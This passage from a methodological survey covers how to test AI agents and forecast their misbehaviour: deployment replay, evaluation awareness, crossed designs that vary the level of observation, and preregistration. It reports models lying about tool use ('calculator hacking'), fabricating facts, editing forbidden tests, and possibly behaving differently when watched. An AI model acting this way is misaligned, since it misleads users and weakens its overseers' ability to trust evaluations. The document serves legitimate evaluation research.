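Across 60 combinations of category and model, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a crude forecast will correlate with the real rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that every rate stayed at GPT-5.2's level.

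Median errors show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the median no-change forecast was also off by a factor of about 1.5.

Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues publicly registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

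| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The scoring rule penalises a forecast *p* by

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

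when *K* of *N* real replies show the behaviour. Errors in common categories therefore usually count for more than equally large percentage errors in rare ones. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast on average. Without lying about tools, it would have lost by much more. Twenty categories are too few to settle which forecast is better.

The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation had a smaller error than a no-change forecast in 8 of them. But this comparison favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong where the rate changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

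The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the real rates. After seeing the results, the team corrected two mistakes. One was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The team published the results at every stage, so readers can see how much the corrections mattered.

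### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the replay software differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. Three rates help to separate these causes:

- *f* is the forecast, from running the new model on the old model's conversations.
- *s* comes from running the new model on conversations that people had with the new model itself.
- *r* is the real rate after release.

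The ratio of the real rate to the forecast is then

*r* / *f* = (*r* / *s*) × (*s* / *f*).

The environment ratio, *r* / *s*, compares the new model's real replies with its replayed ones in conversations from the same period. It is above 1 if the replay misses misbehaviour that occurs in real use, perhaps because a tool works differently in the replay. The conversation-history ratio, *s* / *f*, compares replays that use the same model and software but different conversations. It differs from 1 if people ask the new model for different things, or if earlier replies influence later ones.

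Two invented examples show how the ratios combine:

| Forecast *f* | Rerun *s* | Real rate *r* | Environment ratio | Conversation-history ratio | *r* / *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The forecast in the top row is exactly right because two errors cancel. Fixing only the replay software would double the forecast to 20, while the real rate would stay at 10.

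Williams and colleagues report every error as a factor above 1, regardless of its direction, so two published errors of 2 could cancel out or multiply to a total error of 4.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from the replay environment. According to Williams and colleagues, with a perfect replay environment, no category would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the conversation history therefore accounts for a factor between 0.4 and 2.5, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of between about 8 and 52.

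The team suspects the error arose mainly because the software used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's own, and says it has since fixed this. The error could have misled a release decision, because the forecast implied an 85% drop from GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

Replay did better at discovering calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. An automated search of simulated replies, run in retrospect, would have found it before release. This is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure with exactly that frequency has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200,000 replies.

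### Does replayed work look like a test?

Replay starts from real requests, so it should give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using its real conversations, replays of its own conversations and a range of conventional tests.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the transcript as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
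| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning discusses oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Even if the suspicion rates in the top row are accurate and suspicion stops misbehaviour completely, the difference between 5.38% and 5.12% would change the measured rate of misbehaviour by only about 0.3% of its value. Evaluation awareness therefore seems a much smaller problem here than the replay environment.

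However, as in the UK AISI's case study, the model judged finished transcripts, which may not reveal what it suspected while writing. Similar totals also don't prove that the model can't tell real and replayed conversations apart, since it might suspect different ones. AISI's method of showing a model both kinds side by side is a stricter test.

The figures in the table also come from a model continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations and might notice that the earlier replies are not its own. In one reassuring result, GPT-5.4's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 2.7 of 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 of 100,000 in real use.

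Models stated suspicion less often in replay than in real use. A plausible explanation, from a comment under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less often in a replay without simulated tools.

### Replaying agents that use tools

Tools make replay harder because an agent's next step depends on what the tools return. If the shop's old agent checked the stock of a jacket in medium and the new one checks large, the record contains no answer to the new query.

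*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of replay. A "mock" replay gives the new model the recorded tool results, which works as long as the model makes the same tool calls. A "live" replay repeats the work on real systems, which have changed since the original run. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, replays agent sessions without working tools because the users' computers are not available.

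A live replay also lets an unreleased agent act on real systems, so the test could cause the harm it is supposed to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4. The new model was GPT-5.5. To help it give realistic answers, the tool simulator had access to:

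- the original session, including its tool results and any errors;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions;
- network services, in read-only form.

The team then gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. Random choice would give 50%. But the team had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and both ran on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might still detect differences.

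Comparing misbehaviour rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, its misbehaviour rates were close to those in real use, roughly within the margin of error. The environment ratio was therefore near 1, at least for sessions where OpenAI had the complete code. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

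Outside researchers have no access to such records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues put the average error of forecasts from such data at a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work as in the others, which makes old chat logs a poor substitute for records of agents at work.

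### What the record leaves out

Even with perfect tools, a replay would not show how people adapt to a new agent. Suppose the shop's old agent refused every discount, so customers stopped asking. A new agent grants one, the news spreads, and a week later half the customers ask. Last month's conversations contain hardly any discount requests, so replaying them would barely test how the new agent handles those requests.

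The conversation-history ratio includes this kind of change, but a tester can calculate it only after release. It stayed within a factor of about 2.5 for GPT-5.4, which replaced a similar model in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a large change in what a model can do.

Their method also simulates only one reply per conversation. They report that in early trials, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. Other companies have simulated the customers as well.

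*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with synthetic customers, who respond to what the agent writes, and simulated tool results. Across four versions of one agent, the simulated scores correlated strongly with scores from real conversations. But four versions is a small sample, since a random ranking would put them in the right order one time in 24.

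Nubank uses the simulation to choose which candidates to test on real customers. In one live test, the chosen model raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human by 8.82 percentage points. The screening therefore let a good candidate through, but we can't tell whether it rejected other good ones, because Nubank doesn't test rejected candidates live.

Simulated customers did less well in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026). The two Amazon researchers simulated 67 past marketing experiments, with 1,000 artificial customers in each, and predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time. Always guessing that the new version was better would have been right 57% of the time, and repeating the real experiment would have given the same direction only about 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that their result is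 not clear evidence of predictive skill. The simulated effects were also much too large until the researchers calibrated them with data from before the experiments.

Replay also leaves out the effects of an agent's actions. A replayed purchase does not reduce the shop's stock, and a replayed email reaches nobody who might complain, forward it or act on it. A tool simulator can generate such consequences, but the tester learns how the agent responds to plausible events, not how often they would occur.

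A replay also lacks other agents' responses to anything new. In a replay of Project Deal, Opus could take over a negotiation from Haiku and ask $50 for an item instead of $40. The record would contain the buyer's reply to $40 but not to $50. Nor would it show whether the buyer would have gone to another seller, so a replay can't measure spillover or the total effect of giving everyone a stronger agent.

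### How much of the workplace should a tester rebuild?

A tester who reconstructs past work has to choose which files the agent will see. Many workplace benchmarks provide only the files an expert considers relevant to the task. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured how much this choice affects the results.

One study recreated a pharmaceutical company from materials a real company had donated, with names and details changed. Two experts turned real events at the company into eight tasks, such as auditing a change of supplier. In one condition, the agent could open everything an employee in that job could see, usually hundreds of files. In the other, it received only the files one of the experts had picked, typically nine.

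Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did every task eight times, four times with the whole workplace and twice with each expert's selection, for 192 runs in all. A grader checked the results against 72 criteria.

| | Whole workplace | Expert's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed when it had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |

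The selection raised the pass rate by 8.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). It seems to have helped mainly by sparing agents the search, since they did about equally well in both conditions once they had read the evidence. However, the bottom row is not a randomised comparison, so the evidence that agents find among hundreds of files may belong to easier criteria.

Selecting the files also narrowed Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6, from 14.2 points in the whole workplace to 7.7, perhaps because Opus is better at finding the relevant files. The larger figure is more useful for choosing an agent for a real office, where nobody picks out the nine relevant files beforehand.

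Hua and Lian also report that a task's pass rate differed by 6.6 points on average between the two experts' selections. Much of this could be chance. Each selection gives about 54 graded results per task, and if these were independent, two identical selections would differ by about 6.5 points on average. The experts picked the same files for three of the eight tasks, and even on those tasks the pass rates differed by at least 1.2 points.

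A smaller selection of files does not always make a task easier. In one task, defending a validation decision, agents found the evidence equally often in both conditions, but their pass rate on the criteria was 13.0 points lower with the selected files. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that the agents needed to understand the evidence. The study used only eight tasks from one company, and no colleagues changed files during the work, so the size of these effects elsewhere is uncertain.

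## How can a tester measure the effect of the test itself?

Replay disturbs no one, but it doesn't show how people react. A tester who needs those reactions has to work in the live setting and measure how much the test apparatus changes the result. The most direct way is to vary the apparatus as well as the agent, as psychologists have done with their own measurements since 1949.

### The Solomon four-group design

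Many studies of people begin with a pretest, a measurement taken before the treatment. Suppose researchers want to know whether a course reduces drinking. They ask everyone how much they drink, give half of them the course, and ask again three months later. The first questionnaire may make people drink less even without the course, and it may make those who take the course more receptive to it. Richard Solomon's design separates these effects by giving the pretest to only half of the people who take the course and half of those who don't.

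| Pretest | Course | Drinks per week afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 |
| No | Yes | 13 |
| Yes | No | 15 |
| No | No | 16 |

The course reduces drinking by 5 drinks a week among people who took the pretest and by 3 among those who didn't. The smaller reduction is the one to expect if the course later runs without a questionnaire. The pretest alone reduces drinking by one drink a week. The 2-drink difference between the course's effects in the two groups is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the course depends on whether people took the pretest.

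McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, point out that assessments can bias a trial by changing how receptive treated people are or how the control group behaves. An ordinary two-group trial can't reveal either effect, because everyone in it takes the same assessments. Comparison groups can also receive ordinary teaching, as in *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training*, where they had the usual lessons on stress. Comparing those groups with and without a pretest shows how much practice and memory contribute to the final score.

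Researchers usually look for the interaction first, as in *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults*. If they find none, they combine the evidence from all four groups. In one method, described in MRC CBU's *Solomon's four group design*, they compare the two pretested groups with an adjustment for pretest scores, compare the other two groups without it, and merge the two p-values. For example, p-values of 0.08 and 0.10 for effects in the same direction correspond to z-values of 1.75 and 1.64. Their sum divided by √2 is 2.40, which gives a combined p-value of 0.016.

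A small study can easily miss an interaction between the pretest and the treatment. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health* used the design with 107 students, 25 to 29 in each group. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the pretest changes the treatment's effect by about 1.1 standard deviations, which would be a very large change.

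### Crossing the agent with the apparatus

In a test of an agent, the apparatus replaces the pretest. Suppose the clothing shop wants to know whether version B of its agent breaks fewer rules than version A, for instance by offering fewer unauthorised discounts. It randomly assigns each conversation to one version and one of two levels of observation. At the lower level, the shop only keeps its ordinary logs. At the higher level, the customer sees a research notice, the agent's prompt mentions a supervisor, and an employee sometimes comments on the agent's work. The invented results are the shares of conversations in which the agent breaks a rule.

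| | Version A | Version B | Difference, B − A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logging only | 8% | 5% | −3 |
| Visible test apparatus | 3% | 2.5% | −0.5 |

In the notation of potential outcomes, the interaction is

[*Y*(B, test) − *Y*(A, test)] − [*Y*(B, ordinary) − *Y*(A, ordinary)] = −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5 points.

The shop would make this error if it applied the result of a conventional field test to ordinary use. Such a test would include only the bottom row. Even a perfectly randomised test would correctly find that B is half a point better under supervision but miss five-sixths of the improvement the shop gets without a supervisor.

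The size of an interaction depends on whether the tester compares the versions by ratio or by difference. If the apparatus had cut both rates by 60%, to 3.2% and 2%, B would break 37.5% fewer rules than A at either level of observation, so there would be no interaction in the ratio. But the difference between the versions would shrink from 3 points to 1.2, and the shop would prevent fewer violations per 100 conversations than it might expect. A shop that cares about the number of violations should therefore use the difference.

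Testers also need to measure violations the same way in all four conditions. If they count violations that the supervisor catches but the logs miss, the test apparatus raises the recorded rate while lowering the true one. Graders should score every conversation using only the ordinary logs, even when a supervisor's notes exist. Testers can still use those notes to estimate how many violations the logs miss.

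The apparatus in this example has several parts, so the four conditions can't show which part matters. The shop could randomise the customer notice separately from the prompt about a supervisor, but this would require eight conditions instead of four. If only the prompt lowers the rate, the test is distorting the result by changing the agent's behaviour. If the notice lowers it, customers are probably asking for different things.

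The closest precedent for this design is the UK AISI's experiment in simulated workplaces, which randomised a hint of human review independently of the other features but had no live customers or websites. The sales experiment on 100 websites and Alibaba's test of customer-service agents did not vary the agent and the test apparatus independently in this way.

### How many conversations does it take?

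Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a simple difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ* at the 5% significance level, the number of conversations needed in each condition is approximately

*n* = 2.8² × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the conditions compared) / *δ*².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. With ordinary logging, comparing 8% with 5% takes

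*n* = 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.0475) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055 per version.

For the interaction, all four conditions contribute chance variation, and the difference to detect is 2.5 points:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.0475 + 0.0291 + 0.0244) / 0.025² ≈ 2,190 per condition.

The total is about 8,760 conversations, versus 2,110 for the simple comparison. Detecting an interaction half as large would take roughly four times that total.

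With only 1,055 conversations per condition, the shop would miss the interaction about half the time. If it then concluded that the apparatus made no difference and averaged the two rows, it would estimate B's advantage at 1.75 points instead of 3. Testers face the same two-stage problem when they check for spillover first and then analyse the direct effect.

A smaller test could compare only version A without the apparatus (8%) and with it (3%), which takes about 320 conversations at each level. That would be enough to show the shop that its supervised tests give rates far too low, but not how the apparatus affects the choice between A and B. Without the ordinary-logging row, the shop would need about 16,800 conversations per version to detect the half-point difference between A and B that remains under supervision.

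These numbers hold only if conversations are independent. If the tester assigns whole sites to conditions, the required number of conversations is multiplied by the same factor as with whole markets, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 conversations per site and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. For the crossed test, the tester then needs about 4,270 conversations per condition, or about 850 sites across all conditions.

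Often only the apparatus has to cover a whole site, for example because a notice appears on every page. The tester can then assign the apparatus by site and still randomise A and B within each site. If customers at one site often ask for discounts, both versions have higher rates there, so most of the site's influence cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. The tester estimates the interaction by comparing these differences between sites, which avoids much of the precision lost by assigning the apparatus by site. The estimate of how much the apparatus lowers A's rate doesn't avoid this loss, because it requires comparing A's rates between sites directly.

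The unsupervised conditions would also cause more harm. With 2,190 conversations each, they would produce about 285 violations, compared with 120 in the supervised ones. A shop may accept that if the violations are small discounts. When the violations can't be reversed, a tester would do better to intercept the agent's final action in all four conditions.

### Is any condition free of observation?

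The conversations in the top row are observed too. The shop logs them, the model's developer may monitor them, and a model may act as if it is being tested wherever it runs. The design therefore does not measure how the agent behaves when nobody is watching.

The design compares two levels of observation, so its results can't show how version A would behave with none. Even if a third, intermediate level gave a rate of 5%, it would still be a guess whether version A would break more rules with no logs at all. The shop doesn't need to know this, because it will go on logging conversations after the test. The lower level of observation only has to match ordinary use.

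The objection is stronger if the "ordinary" condition isn't ordinary. Employees may know about the study and look after the shop's website more carefully, or managers may read the logs more often. The shop can compare version A's results in this condition with its logs from before the study. A rate of 8% in both would suggest that the hidden parts of the study changed little, although a change in season could mask an effect.

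A tester can't easily leave out consent, because customers who see no notice don't know they are taking part, and the EU's AI Act generally requires informed consent when testing high-risk uses such as recruitment. Some medical trials use a design by the statistician Marvin Zelen, which assigns patients first and then asks for consent only from those who would receive the experimental treatment. This keeps the comparison group closer to ordinary care. But if the request itself changes behaviour, researchers can't separate its effect from the treatment's, because only the treatment group is asked. Where everyone must consent, a tester can still vary how often people are reminded of the study afterwards.

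### Reducing the distortion

Several other tools reduce the test's effect without measuring it directly. They address different ways a test can distort its results, and testers have tried only some of these tools with agents.

| Tool | Distortion it addresses | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept anyway | Reactions of the agent and of people | Field tests of agents, including sales and customer service |
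| Sham apparatus | Unequal reactions in the two conditions | Laboratory tests of agents |
| Hidden assignments | Expectations of participants and graders | An audit in the sales experiment |
| Run-in period | Novelty, mainly for people | Proposed here by analogy with trials on people |
| Wash-out period | Leftovers in memory or in a shared market | Switchback experiments |
| Staged removal | Dependence on the apparatus | Apparently untried with agents |

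A shop already records purchases, refunds and complaints, so a tester can use these records without adding anything for the agent or the customers to notice. But the shop keeps them to run its business, not to study the agent. A refund, for example, doesn't show that the agent lied. Complaint counts can mislead if one version of the agent deceives customers so skilfully that fewer of them complain.

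A sham apparatus gives the comparison condition the same visible additions as the treatment. If an employee reads along with the new agent, an employee also reads along with the old one. This stops the tester from crediting the new agent with the employee's work. In the bottom row of the crossed example, both versions had the same apparatus, but the comparison was still wrong for ordinary use. A sham makes the comparison fair under the conditions of the test, which improves internal validity but not necessarily external validity.

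Hiding assignments, or masking (also called blinding), keeps people from treating the two versions differently because they know which is which. Graders need masking as much as customers do. In the crossed test, graders should not know which conversations had a supervisor, so someone has to remove the supervisor's comments from the transcripts before grading. If the agent answered those comments, removing them may not be enough to hide the condition. The tester can check whether masking worked by asking graders to guess the condition and comparing their guesses with chance. The tester can only partly mask the agent, since it has to read its own instructions, but can at least avoid file names such as "control".

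During a run-in period, the apparatus is in place but the results don't count yet. Suppose a notice reduces complaints by 40% in the first week and this effect halves every week. The reduction averages about 19% over the first four weeks but is only 2.5% in the fifth. A run-in works for regular customers, who get used to the notice, but does little for a shop where most visitors are new and see it for the first time.

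A wash-out period is a gap after a change of condition, during which the tester ignores the results. It gives people time to stop reacting to a supervisor who has left, and gives a shared market time to settle. An agent's memory won't fade in the same way. If it contains a note that a supervisor reads every chat, the note will still be there after a month, so the tester has to restore an earlier copy of the memory.

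In a staged removal, the tester takes the apparatus away at different times in different places. For example, a company with twelve shops could withdraw the supervisor from three randomly chosen shops each month and compare them with the shops that still have one. Psychologists similarly start a treatment at different times for different people, because a change that follows each start is unlikely to be a coincidence. The company can also stop the removals if the first three shops do badly. But an agent that has worked under supervision for months may have saved corrections in its memory, so it may behave differently after the removal from an agent that never had a supervisor. The company could measure that difference by leaving some shops unsupervised from the start.

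### Changing one component at a time

Even a careful tester can change more than intended. In the Columbia experiment on Moltbook, the control agent had a different wake-up message from some of the agents it was compared with. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, software that makes such mistakes easier to avoid. The researcher declares a complete baseline, including the model, instructions, tools and memory, then specifies only what each condition changes. Everything else carries over from the baseline.

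TRACE runs on Pi, an open-source program that also powers OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents. TRACE logs what the model receives and does without showing the model the logging tool, and it ignores instruction files on the researcher's computer. It can also run trials in random order, so that a provider's unannounced model update doesn't affect only one condition.

Hagar used it to study whether a sentence in an agent's memory changes which sources the agent cites about the 2026 US midterm elections. Six models each answered five questions ten times under each of ten memory conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials. For each question, every model received the same ten search results. A memory that the user liked a publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points.

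One condition was a sham, a memory that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. On average, it had no detectable effect, so the presence of a memory alone doesn't explain the large results. But the statistical significance of a smaller effect depended on the comparison. A memory that the user was a Democrat shifted citations to the left by 0.035 on a scale from −1 to 1 compared with no memory, which was not significant. Compared with the houseplant memory, the shift was 0.05, and its 95% interval excluded zero. The two estimates are close, and the difference in significance is a reason to choose the main comparison beforehand.

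Averages over models can hide differences between them, just as averages over levels of observation can. A memory that the user distrusted the media raised the citation rate for an article with false or conspiratorial claims by 6.3 points on average. But the rate rose by 30 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 14 for Claude Fable 5.1, fell by 6 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and stayed at zero for the three OpenAI models. Only the increase for Opus 5.5 was statistically significant.

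TRACE has so far been tested only in this laboratory trial. Hagar acknowledges that the trial doesn't reproduce commercial products and that its fixed search results leave out the live web. A field tester could still use TRACE before involving any customers, declaring the supervisor prompt as one of the conditions to see whether the prompt alone changes the agent's behavior.

### Randomising within a run

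A supervisor can affect some steps of an agent's work more than others, but comparing whole runs can't show this. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise within each run instead. Each time the agent reaches a suitable point, such as a proposed tool call, the software randomly decides whether a reviewer checks the call or the agent proceeds directly. The agent then continues, and the software makes a new random choice at the next suitable point.

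The effect of reviewing one tool call depends on whether later calls are also reviewed. Suppose a run has two tool calls, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time with no review, 70% when only one call is reviewed, and 72% when both are. Reviewing the first call then raises the success rate by 10 percentage points if the second is not reviewed, but by only 2 points if it is.

- If nobody reviews the second call, reviewing the first adds 10 points.
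- If a coin toss decides about the second call, reviewing the first adds 6 points on average, halfway between 10 and 2.
- A policy of reviewing both adds 12 points over never reviewing, not 20.

Sawarni and colleagues estimate all three kinds of effect from the same runs. The estimate of the second follows almost directly from the random assignment. The estimates of the other two rely on a statistical model of how a review's effect varies with the run's history, and could be wrong if that model is wrong.

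They checked the model on τ-bench Retail, a benchmark with simulated shop customers, using an agent based on OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano. They used 2,280 randomised runs to predict the benefit of nine review policies, such as reviewing every request for order details, then tested each policy in 456 further runs. The measured benefit fell within the predicted 95% interval for eight of the nine. This is encouraging, although wide intervals make this check easier to pass.

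In another experiment, on coding tasks, the intervention was a message encouraging the agent to edit tests it was forbidden to change. The message raised the violation rate by 5.7 points (2.3 to 9.2) when at least 80% of the tests already passed, but by only 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2) when fewer than half did. It apparently had more effect when the agent was close to finishing. The effect also looked larger after the fifth failed attempt than after the first (9.4 points compared with 3.3), but the intervals for these two estimates overlap too much for a firm conclusion.

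The method produces many such comparisons, which makes false discoveries likely. For a simulated phone assistant, Sawarni and colleagues report results for 49 groups of tool calls without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect on any group, two or three of the 49 intervals would, on average, exclude zero by chance. They recommend confirming promising results in a separate trial.

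In a live test, the same coin toss could decide whether a human supervisor offers help at each predefined point. This would measure the supervisor's contribution, which Alibaba's experiment could not isolate. The steps without an offer would not all be unobserved, because a supervisor's message stays in the agent's context and the agent still knows about the supervisor at later steps. Testers could find out how long this influence lasts by sending a single message and measuring its effect on the steps that follow.

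So far, the method has been tried only on benchmarks and with fairly small models. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, already randomises agents among real users, but only once per session. Its platform handled 128,244 sessions in one week. Arena's method also allows random assignment of tools and instructions, but its first ranking varies only the main model. Every session has approve and disapprove buttons, which may prompt users to give feedback or judge the work more critically. The experiment can't measure the buttons' effect because it has no comparison group without them.

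### Finding the cause of a failure

A failure in a live test isn't always caused by the agent. In Dentsu's shopping test, an order could fail because of the agent, the bank or the retailer. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) propose an "agentic living lab" that records enough about each case to distinguish between these causes. It records who authorised the agent, what the agent tried to do, what the other parties did, and what evidence exists of the outcome.

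Wang and colleagues distinguish nine causes of failure: the agent, its authority, a contract, the test's model of the world, the environment, the technical stand-in for reality, the evaluator, the governance of the test, and a simulated person. For example, an AI travel agent might book a hotel that a customer in a wheelchair can't use. The agent is at fault if it ignored an accessibility rule, but the test's model of the world is at fault if the testers forgot to include that rule.

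Such labels are useful for sorting cases, but they depend on a reviewer's judgement, and a failure can have several causes. An experiment gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping everything fixed except one safeguard, such as a check that blocks unauthorised purchases, and running the same cases with the safeguard on and off. The tester states beforehand which result would count against the safeguard.

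They also recommend repeating a test with a different simulated customer. If agent A beats agent B with one customer and loses with the other, the tester has to report that the result depends on the simulation. This rule is easy to apply but crude. Two equally good agents would swap places about half the time by chance. In the clothing shop's crossed test, B is better at both levels of observation, so a tester who checked only which agent did better would miss that the apparatus hides most of B's advantage. The size of the difference and its interval are more informative.

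The living lab is still a proposal. Wang and colleagues have published data formats and a small program that checks some of the rules, but their travel and factory cases are constructed, and they present no evidence that reviewers would agree on the causes of real failures.

### Committing to a plan

All these designs leave the tester with choices, and a tester who makes them after seeing the results can find an effect that isn't there. Preregistration reduces this risk by having the tester publish the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that experiments with agents especially need it, because they involve many defensible choices and each attempt costs very little.

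Vaccaro illustrates this with anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. She ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment on language models, varying features such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robust finding.

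In her proposed template, researchers list the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding responses and the main statistical test. They also report how many prompts and models they tried during development, because readers can't judge the risk of a false positive from a plan that mentions only the prompt that worked. If a treatment has no effect and someone tests it with 15 independent prompts, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

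Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little value when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can repeat it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions without reporting them, and that published code reproduces only the version the researcher kept. Her reply is convincing for laboratory experiments. A five-month test on live websites is much harder to repeat, so researchers are more likely to try different outcomes, exclusions and subgroups in the analysis than to rerun the test. Vaccaro also discusses the objection that researchers can explore first and register afterwards. The template's questions about earlier trials don't prevent this, but a researcher who wanted to hide those trials would have to lie rather than merely leave them out.

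The template is a proposal, but preregistration is already in use for AI systems, as with OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour. Preregistration limits only the tester's freedom, so it does not address how customers or agents react to a test. An agent with a browser might also find a public plan and learn that it is being tested, so a tester may want to register a time-stamped plan and keep it private until the test ends.

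For a crossed test, the plan should list everything that counts as apparatus, state whether the tester will measure the interaction as a difference or a ratio, and specify what the tester will do if the interaction remains uncertain. With 1,055 conversations per condition, the clothing shop would estimate the interaction to within about 2.5 points, so the test could easily fail to distinguish a true interaction of 2.5 points from zero. If the shop wants to know how the agents behave in ordinary use, it can commit to basing its decision on the ordinary-logging conditions alone, whatever the interaction test shows.
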